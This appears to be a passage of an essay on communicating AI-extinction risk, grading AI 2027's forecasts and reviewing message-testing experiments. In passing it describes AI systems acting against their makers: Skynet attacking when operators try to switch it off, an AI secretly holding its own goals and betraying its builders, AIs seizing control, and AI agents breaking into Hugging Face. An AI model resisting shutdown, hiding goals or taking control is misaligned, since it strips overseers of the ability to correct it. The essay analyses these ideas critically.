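| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |

The programming score may understate progress, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the test rejected correct solutions to many of its problems. The 65% also depends on how the team combined the results. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but the team averaged by category because it thought seven predictions about computing power were too many.

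To see what 65% implies, count from April 2025. In the story, AI takes off between January and December 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this becomes

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

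The scenario's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had already passed $65 billion. The fictional company is also worth $2.5 trillion, whereas OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at about $1.4 trillion. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credited the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write the scenario, so he is not impartial, but Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents supports his claim.

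The grades cover the least frightening parts of the story. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about whether the AI secretly has goals of its own. A good score for 2025 is a reason to take the team's forecasts of business and programming seriously, but it is weak evidence that they are right about whether an AI would betray the people who built it.

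Even so, few other warnings about ASI allow any grading at all. Some critics responded with forecasts of their own. One, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 and that AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Others bet money, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a round-up of early reactions, records. The researcher Jan Kulveit agreed to pay $800 if the new scenario proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 one, and to receive $100 if it didn't. He profits on average only if the chance of equal accuracy is below

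100 ÷ (100 + 800) = 11%

so he was apparently very confident that the new one would do worse.

### Reach and effect

Far more people have probably watched *AI 2027* than read it. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released a film version on YouTube called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. The film's makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by late December, and in March 2026 ChanaMessinger and Floyd reported in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million.

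Those 8.9 million views came to 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes each, so the average viewer saw less than a third of the film and probably missed both endings. The film cost about $160,000 to make, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The makers say they had no good data on who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. Their guesses at the value of an hour of viewing ranged from a third to a three-hundredth of that of an hour spent reading their website.

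The story drew less attention elsewhere. A survey of reactions in China found some press coverage but only one full translation, which had 105 views.

After two films built around stories, the same team wanted to cover the whole argument about the danger of ASI at least once, so they based their third film on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book relies less on its story than *AI 2027* does. Its first part argues that companies cannot control what a superhuman AI would want. Its middle part describes how an AI called Sable destroys humanity, but only as an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as it is easier to predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game than which moves it will make. They therefore don't need to defend dates, but they also give readers few predictions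 to check before it is too late.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found its argument clear but hard to accept, while the reviewer in *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. Neither sales nor reviews show whether it changed readers' minds. The YouGov poll of spring 2026, conducted months after publication, found that 22% of Americans agreed with the claim in the book's title, but there is no earlier result for comparison.

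In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people who fear AI, people who welcome it and people who run AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. The story is about how he makes up his mind, so the film doesn't need a forecast. It can show viewers that a sensible person may worry about AI, but not how the danger would come about.

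In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, for friends and relatives outside the technology industry. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most were carrying on as usual. He wrote mainly about jobs, saying that AI could already do the technical part of his work and that people in other professions would soon have the same experience.

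The comparison to February 2020 is effective because readers remember how quickly their lives changed that spring. But it assumes that the warnings about AI will also come true, which is what Shumer had to prove. Most people have forgotten the warnings that proved exaggerated. Swine flu in 2009, for example, turned out much milder than many experts had feared, and an essay that compared AI to early 2009 would have suggested that fears about AI were exaggerated too.

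Shumer's essay had tens of millions of views on X. Those views are even weaker evidence of attention than views of a film, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it.

Opinion polls cannot show what any of these works achieved. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could endanger humanity was about the same in October 2026 as in May 2023, but the works may still have changed some minds. If all 10 million views of the *AI 2027* film had come from different American adults, it would have reached about 4% of them. If it had persuaded half of those viewers and changed nobody else's mind, the national figure would have risen by 2 percentage points, which a typical poll couldn't distinguish from chance.

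The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Lifland believes the scenario convinced many people that AI could advance quickly, and that newcomers to AI safety who arrive through it have a clearer idea of the danger than others. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. That doesn't mean any senator changed their mind, and Congress had separate reasons to listen by then because AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

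### The price of detail

Every detail a writer adds makes a story less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step is a good bet, but the whole story is about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

Added detail can make a story feel more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, although a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as a break that follows an invasion.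 The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

*AI 2027* can lead to the same mistake. Lifland recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story, because nobody can predict such goals precisely. This doesn't weaken the conclusion much, since an AI with other goals might act the same way. His doubt about the ending matters much more, because he thinks it less than 50% likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone even after taking over. Keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Several of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. A viewer who saw only the disastrous ending would not guess that its writers had such doubts.

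Leaving details out has its own cost. Lifland pointed out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, then "nothing extraordinary" is the best guess for every single month. Over five years, however, the chance of getting through without any such event is

0.97^60 ≈ 16%

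A realistic scenario therefore has to include some unlikely events, and critics can object to each one. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few.

Defenders of a scenario can reply, as the website does, that it is only one of many paths to the same outcome. This is a fair point, because an unlikely story can illustrate a likely outcome. Ten mutually exclusive stories with a 3% chance each would together give the outcome a 30% chance. But the reply is unconvincing until someone shows that the other paths exist and that their combined probability is substantial.

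The paths may also depend on the same uncertain step. If all ten stories require AI to take over AI research, and that has a 20% chance of happening, then the chance that any of them comes true is at most 20%, and adding an eleventh story of the same kind doesn't raise that limit. Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on this step, so readers who doubt it, as Newport did, need an argument for the step itself. A fair count must also include the paths on which progress stalls or people keep control.

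Few people have done this work. Kokotajlo's team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by the entries. Governments and think tanks often write several scenarios at once. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five, which officials can use to test whether a policy would work in different futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* concludes that significant change lies ahead in all five of the think tank's own scenarios. However, the think tank chose which five to include, so the agreement may reflect that choice, and "significant change" is much easier to establish than ASI.

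A story can also serve a purpose without being likely. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 sequel, describes what the team thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay ASI from 2030 to 2040. Such a plan only has to be possible and worth attempting, so a 33% chance of success would not be a reason to reject it if the alternatives were worse.

### Nielsen's dilemma

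Sceptics often say that warnings about ASI sound like bad science fiction and ask for a detailed, plausible account of how it would cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks the request is reasonable but may be impossible to meet. He describes three obstacles, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

- If a human can describe the method in detail, then finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence.
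- If the case is strong enough, people will probably act on it and prevent the catastrophe, so the prediction will not come true.
- The most convincing evidence would be a workable plan for killing everyone, which responsible people don't want to develop or publish.

A vague explanation of how an ASI could make a deadly virus leaves the sceptic unconvinced. A precise one may help a terrorist, and the sceptic can still answer that the problem is the virus and that laboratories need better security. The ASI might in any case use a method that nobody has thought of.

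Nielsen contrasts this with the warning about nuclear weapons that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Franklin Roosevelt. They could explain which materials would split and how a chain reaction would follow. Even so, Admiral William Leahy, a senior wartime adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, said the bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses Leahy's mistake to show how implausible a real danger can look to a competent person who lacks one crucial piece of knowledge.

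He also suspects that training affects which scenarios seem plausible. Physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power ordinary matter may contain, while economists think in terms of scarcity and are less impressed. If he is right, the same story will persuade some experts and bore others, and adding detail won't necessarily help.

The dilemma is real, but it applies only to some kinds of detail. *AI 2027* describes in detail who makes each decision, what they know and why they don't stop, but says little about how to make the weapon that kills everyone. Writers can safely publish details about decisions, and don't need to think like a superintelligence to write them, because humans make most of the decisions. These details also show what people could change, such as who gets to vote on slowing down. They won't satisfy a sceptic who believes that an AI could gain control of factories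 and laboratories but doubts that it could kill everyone. The dilemma explains why scenarios don't answer that doubt, but it doesn't give the sceptic a reason to believe an AI could do it.

### What The Terminator taught people

Stories about machines that destroy humanity are much older than chatbots. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill every human except one. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer make contact, join forces and take control of the world. In *AI 2027*, an American AI and a Chinese one make a similar deal.

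*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are the most familiar examples. The Minnesota truck driver the AP interviewed named the film and explained, "People relate to that," according to the Los Angeles Times. The film gives a speaker a useful starting point because almost everyone already understands that a machine could turn on its makers. This is another reason to doubt the campaigners' second premise.

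The films are also closer to the serious arguments than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer Skynet attacks only after its frightened operators try to switch it off. It fires missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian response to destroy its enemies in America. Researchers who worry about ASI discuss both possibilities, that it would act to protect itself and that it would get people to do most of the killing.

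Other parts of the films are misleading. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, which suggests that an AI without consciousness would be safe. Its robots look like people and fight with guns, and human soldiers can defeat them. This creates suspense, but it means the audience sees a machine only slightly cleverer than its opponents. The disastrous ending of *AI 2027* would not suit an action film. There is no war, and after people lose control at the end of 2027, they enjoy two prosperous years before they come to any harm.

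Fiction can also make a warning easier to dismiss, because people who have enjoyed films about a danger may assume it is only fiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland respond in a footnote to their scenario that many things that sounded like science fiction became real in the past decade. That is a good reason not to reject an idea just because it sounds like science fiction, but not a reason to accept it, since time travel sounds like science fiction too.

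### Is superintelligence a charismatic threat?

Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that films make people worry about ASI too much. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to dangers. Weber used it for leaders whom followers treat as having superhuman powers. Conservationists face a similar problem, because people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

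Agar and Vilaça's argument relies on the psychologist Elke Weber's suggestion that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying more about Skynet leaves less worry for duller dangers. Their main example is climate change, which they say people in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights. They also mention lost jobs and the environmental harm from AI.

They then distinguish two causes of increased worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, while an extrinsic cause, such as an exciting film, raises worry without adding evidence. For example, the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus destroys civilization, gave viewers no good reason to fear fungi, but a study showing that a warmer climate was helping related fungi to infect mice would have done so.

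The distinction is useful, but it cannot show that people worry too much. Agar and Vilaça say they have not assessed how likely a hostile ASI is or how soon it might come. Without that assessment, nobody can say how much worry is right, and a film might just as well move people from too little worry towards the correct amount. They accept this for climate change, agreeing that *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) helped by making the climate crisis more charismatic, even though it showed a sudden ice age that scientists don't expect. One could defend *The Terminator* on the same grounds.

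In the ABC poll, extinction came last among the risks people thought high, well behind hacking and lost jobs. The polls don't suggest, then, that fear of Skynet has displaced other worries about AI either. Testing whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms requires experiments.

When Agar and Vilaça published their paper in March 2025, they could reasonably say that the language models of the day were very different from Skynet. The break-in at Hugging Face 16 months later was an intrinsic cause for concern by their definition, because it was new evidence. It justifies more worry about losing control of AI than about extinction, because it did not show that ASI was near.

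Their argument is more convincing about Skynet than about ASI in general. A person watching for a robot army may overlook a government that hands one decision after another to software because the software makes better decisions and rival governments are doing the same. That process would be slow, undramatic and mostly popular, and it is roughly how people lose control in *AI 2027*.

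## What tests of messages have found

The makers of the *AI 2027* film could count its views but had no good way to find out whether it changed what viewers thought. Experiments can measure this for shorter videos and texts, and are the most direct test of the campaigners' fifth premise, that concrete communication closes the gap between the attention people give ASI and the attention the evidence supports.

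The cheapest method is to ask people a question, show them an article and ask again. In an invented example, their average estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity rises from 10% to 17%. The article may have persuaded them, but they may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or thought harder the second time. A control group answers the question twice without reading the article, which shows how much the estimate would have risen anyway. If the control group's estimate rises from 10% to 14%, the article accounts for only 3 of the 7 points.

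This comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike at the start. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random, because if participants could choose, those who already worry about AI might pick the frightening article. A second survey some weeks later shows whether the effect lasts. Even an experiment with a comparison group, random assignment and a follow-up survey measures only how much a message changes people's views, not whether it makes those views more accurate.

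### Asking before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to threats to humanity, ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022, for its study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, it showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

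The Observatory also asked people, before and after, to list three events that could cause human extinction. It counted people as more aware if they added AI to their second list or placed it higher than before, and 40% did. But it didn't subtract the people who placed AI lower or dropped it, so random changes between the two lists could only raise the figure.

In April 2023 the group tested seven more news items on 50 Americans each. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives these average changes:

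| News item | Estimated chance of extinction | Concern, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNBC video | +9 points | +1.3 |
| CNN video | +9 points | +1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| Fox News video | about +8 points | +0.7 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about +4 points | +0.9 |

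The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence, but with 50 people per item the evidence for that is thin. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the difference between two items would have a margin of error of

1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 8 points

so even the gap between Yudkowsky's article and the one from Fox News could be chance.

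Participants also said whether laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said yes rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories refused rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, among people who had watched the CNN and CNBC videos, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued for that pause. People may be more willing to support a policy when a message recommends it, or they may have repeated what they had just heard.

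The share of participants who listed AI among their three possible causes of extinction before reading anything also rose between the two rounds, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. (The Existential Risk Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is a rise of 78%.) The group's later *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* put the share at 24%. ChatGPT became famous between the two rounds, so the news may have done more than any single message to make people connect AI with extinction.

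A live event gave similar results. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

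Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. This suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, and an hour of argument may have made some people feel they had known very little. The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

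Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This evidence is weaker still, because he asked people to judge how their own views had changed. People who were already worried may say they are "more concerned" just to show that they agree.

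### An argument about music

One informal study shows why a control matters. Nathan Young and a colleague had collected arguments about AI risk for the website of AI Impacts, a research group, and wanted to know which ones the public found convincing. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small surveys from 2024 with about 570 participants in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or leave humanity with little power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

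One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Young and his colleague introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked lower at raising their estimates, but not last. Some people may have rated it highly because they found it a good argument about music. Either way, a high rating is poor evidence that a message has persuaded anyone of its conclusion.

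In the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, excluding the dummy argument. Counting only the rises, as the Observatory did, would suggest that the arguments had worked on a fifth of the public. Some of the changes came from the way people entered their answers. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

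The first of the four surveys printed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average, but Soares was there to answer them. The survey's sample was tiny, but a test that shows people only one side may exaggerate the effect the same message would have in a newspaper or an election, where opponents reply.

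The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human failings, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or events moving too fast. Arguments about hostile or superior machines came next, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. As a commenter pointed out, this is probably because participants read that experts put the risk at around 5%, while their own average estimate was 24%. Deferring to the experts would therefore have lowered that average. With roughly 45 people per argument, the exact order means little.

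### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of warnings about ASI are more concerned with the warnings' effects than with whether they are true. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, and urged people to talk about the harm AI does today. The critics have in mind biased decisions, fake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. Some add that companies benefit when the public worries about imaginary machines instead of the companies' actual products. Agar and Vilaça argue that people have a limited amount of worry, which suggests that worrying about ASI could leave less for present harms.

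The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the experiments, which ran between February and June 2024 in the United States, except for half of the second, which ran in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

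Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely such harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were in the group that read about existential threats than in the control group.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
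| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their p-values upwards because, even if all 69 effects were zero, about three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

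The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This effect was small but appeared in both experiments that used the scale. Only one of the other seven rows is negative, though all seven should be if worry about extinction displaced worry about present harms. The negative row is from the second experiment, where readers thought immediate harms would matter less, and it just missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment did not repeat that result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely.

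Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the two as about equal in impact. This matches the ranking of risks in the ABC poll.

The experiment doesn't settle the political version of the objection. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Participants also read five headlines only once, so the result may not hold for people exposed to three years of news coverage.

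The political version of the objection requires evidence for several more causal steps. Critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts the world by encouraging hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the fast development that followed made people worry about extinction. Testing this would require records of budgets and legislative time, not surveys.

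### Nearer dates and individual victims

If people ignore ASI because it seems remote, telling them that it is close should make them care more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this prediction about job losses. They surveyed 2,440 US adults (in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). Three randomly chosen groups each read that "transformative AI" would lead to job losses by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group did not get this message.

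*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that messages with earlier dates generally produced no more concern than those with later dates. The three messages together made people more concerned than the control group about losing jobs to technology, but didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

The experiment doesn't prove that nearness is irrelevant, because the texts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Someone who reads "2026" and doesn't believe it won't feel that the danger is near. Many Americans hear predictions about technology all the time, so one more date in a survey may have little effect.

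Research on climate change suggests that messages saying superintelligence is near would have a small effect even if people believed them. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by about 2%. None of the 11 kinds got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and some made them do less. Gloomy messages did make people more willing to share information on social media, so counting shares alone would have made those messages look successful.

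Another way to make a danger concrete is to describe one person it harms. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had a version about an individual victim and a version with statistics. Both versions raised concern about AI, but the stories about individuals raised it significantly more, and readers found them more vivid. The paper's summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

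The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So a story can work even if the danger it describes hasn't happened yet. But a nerve agent kills in a way people already understand, and a person is responsible for using it. None of the stories was about ASI. A story about one victim of ASI would leave out the main point, that everyone else would be a victim too.

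A commenter on Ward's study argued that raising concern should count as success only if readers also come to understand something true. There is some evidence that stories can fail this test. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to show people how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In an experiment about science funding, people said in 13% of the comments on the tool's failings that it had made them think about a personal predicament instead of the policy. Similarly, a reader moved by a story about a boy and a chatbot may want better chatbots for children but have no opinion on whether anyone should build an ASI.

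### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public and that campaigns should start with jobs and children. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so this is a campaign's own research. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average.

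Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more likely to lose. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Wording also mattered. Mental health scored low largely because of one message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

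This method ranks messages without measuring whether any of them works. If 8% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 5% would sign after reading about extinction, most respondents might rank jobs first, even though the extinction message would also gain many signatures. The ranking would be the same if neither message gained any. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In their own focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people care deeply about AI and jobs but rarely connect the subject with politics, because they see retraining as their own responsibility.

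Trippenbach and colleagues attribute existential risk's low score to its lack of immediate personal stakes. They also argue that people dismiss reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They support these claims with experiments on other subjects and didn't test the claims on AI. The wider evidence on fear is less discouraging. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. They found that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger, and showed no sign of backfiring.

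An older theory, by the communication researcher Kim Witte, is more relevant to ASI. It predicts that people who think a danger is serious but see nothing they can do about it will try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. The Minnesota truck driver who said he had no control over AI seems to fit the first half of this description. Researchers could test the theory by giving two random groups the same warning about ASI and telling only one of them about a bill before Congress and how to contact a representative. If Witte is right, the group that wasn't told about the bill should be more likely to turn down another article on the subject.

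People may also rank extinction last because they think other problems matter more. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who did, was that other priorities, especially climate change, were more important. A more vivid account of ASI would not necessarily change their minds.

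In July and August 2026, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the first script, which relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script instead told the story of a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face, and participants stopped regarding catastrophic risks as implausible. Most had not heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified.

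The result gives some support to the fifth premise, but the groups were not part of a randomized experiment, and the write-up reports no scores or numbers of participants. The second script also included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Either of these changes could also have helped.

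Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported all six policies in the script, such as testing by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners may not need to convince people about ASI to win support for rules on AI. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger about chatbots and children could lead to independent audits and testing before release, which might later help with greater dangers, though they admit this isn't guaranteed. A law that requires chatbots to be tested for teenagers' safety could still leave a company free to train an ASI.

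Most of these tests did not compare the themes directly. Headlines about extinction raised belief that AI could cause it, stories about victims raised concern, and warnings about job losses raised concern without raising support for policies. The evidence for large gains in support for policies is weaker. It comes from the Observatory's before-and-after surveys and Wilson's pilot, in which people judged their own change of mind. Engagious's script covered people using AI to gain control over others and companies that don't take safety seriously, but it combined both themes with everything else, so it is unclear how well either would do by itself. An experiment could give randomly assigned groups the same facts about the break-in, blaming the machine in one version and OpenAI's carelessness in the other.

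It is also unclear whether anyone has tested the word "superintelligence" against "AGI" or "advanced AI". Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey randomly assigned people to read about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", then asked whether the technology needed careful management. The choice of term didn't change the answers, according to an appendix from GovAI, the research centre that published the survey. That was four years before ChatGPT, when all three terms were probably equally vague to most people. "Superintelligence" might make a larger difference now, particularly since Trump gave "super intelligence", written as two words, another meaning.

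### How long the effects last

Almost all these results are based on what people said within minutes of reading or watching something. The Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted, but suggested, based on earlier research, that about half would persist. Hoes and Gilardi don't report a follow-up survey either.

Research on election campaigns suggests how much of a message's effect might last. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes experiments in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland had short conversations with a chatbot about candidates or a ballot measure. More than a month later, about a third of the persuasive effect remained. If the same share lasted in the Observatory's first study, its rise of 6.8 percentage points would shrink to a little over 2, even if the news items had caused the whole rise. A chatbot that answers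 a voter's own questions may also leave a stronger impression than an article does.

The effects of repeated messages might last longer, and a real event can prompt such messages for weeks, but opponents repeat their messages too. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that people who try to explain AI safety to the public are largely guessing, and it proposes a research centre modelled on earlier work in climate communication. Such a centre could start with a fairly simple experiment that gives randomly assigned groups a warning about ASI, the same warning with a reply from a critic, or an article on another subject. Two months later, it could ask all three groups how likely they think ASI is, when they expect it and whether they have done anything about it.

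## Who gives the warning and whether they are believed

Few people can check a warning about ASI for themselves. Judging whether the next frontier model will be able to take over AI research, for example, requires access to unreleased models and enough training to interpret the tests. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that people without technical knowledge therefore rely on cues from elites, on metaphors and on "folk theories" about AI. Taking other people's word is normal, and it is how most of us know that smoking causes cancer. Unlike doctors on smoking, however, experts disagree about ASI, so the public also has to decide which of them to believe.

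### Knowledge, independence and cost

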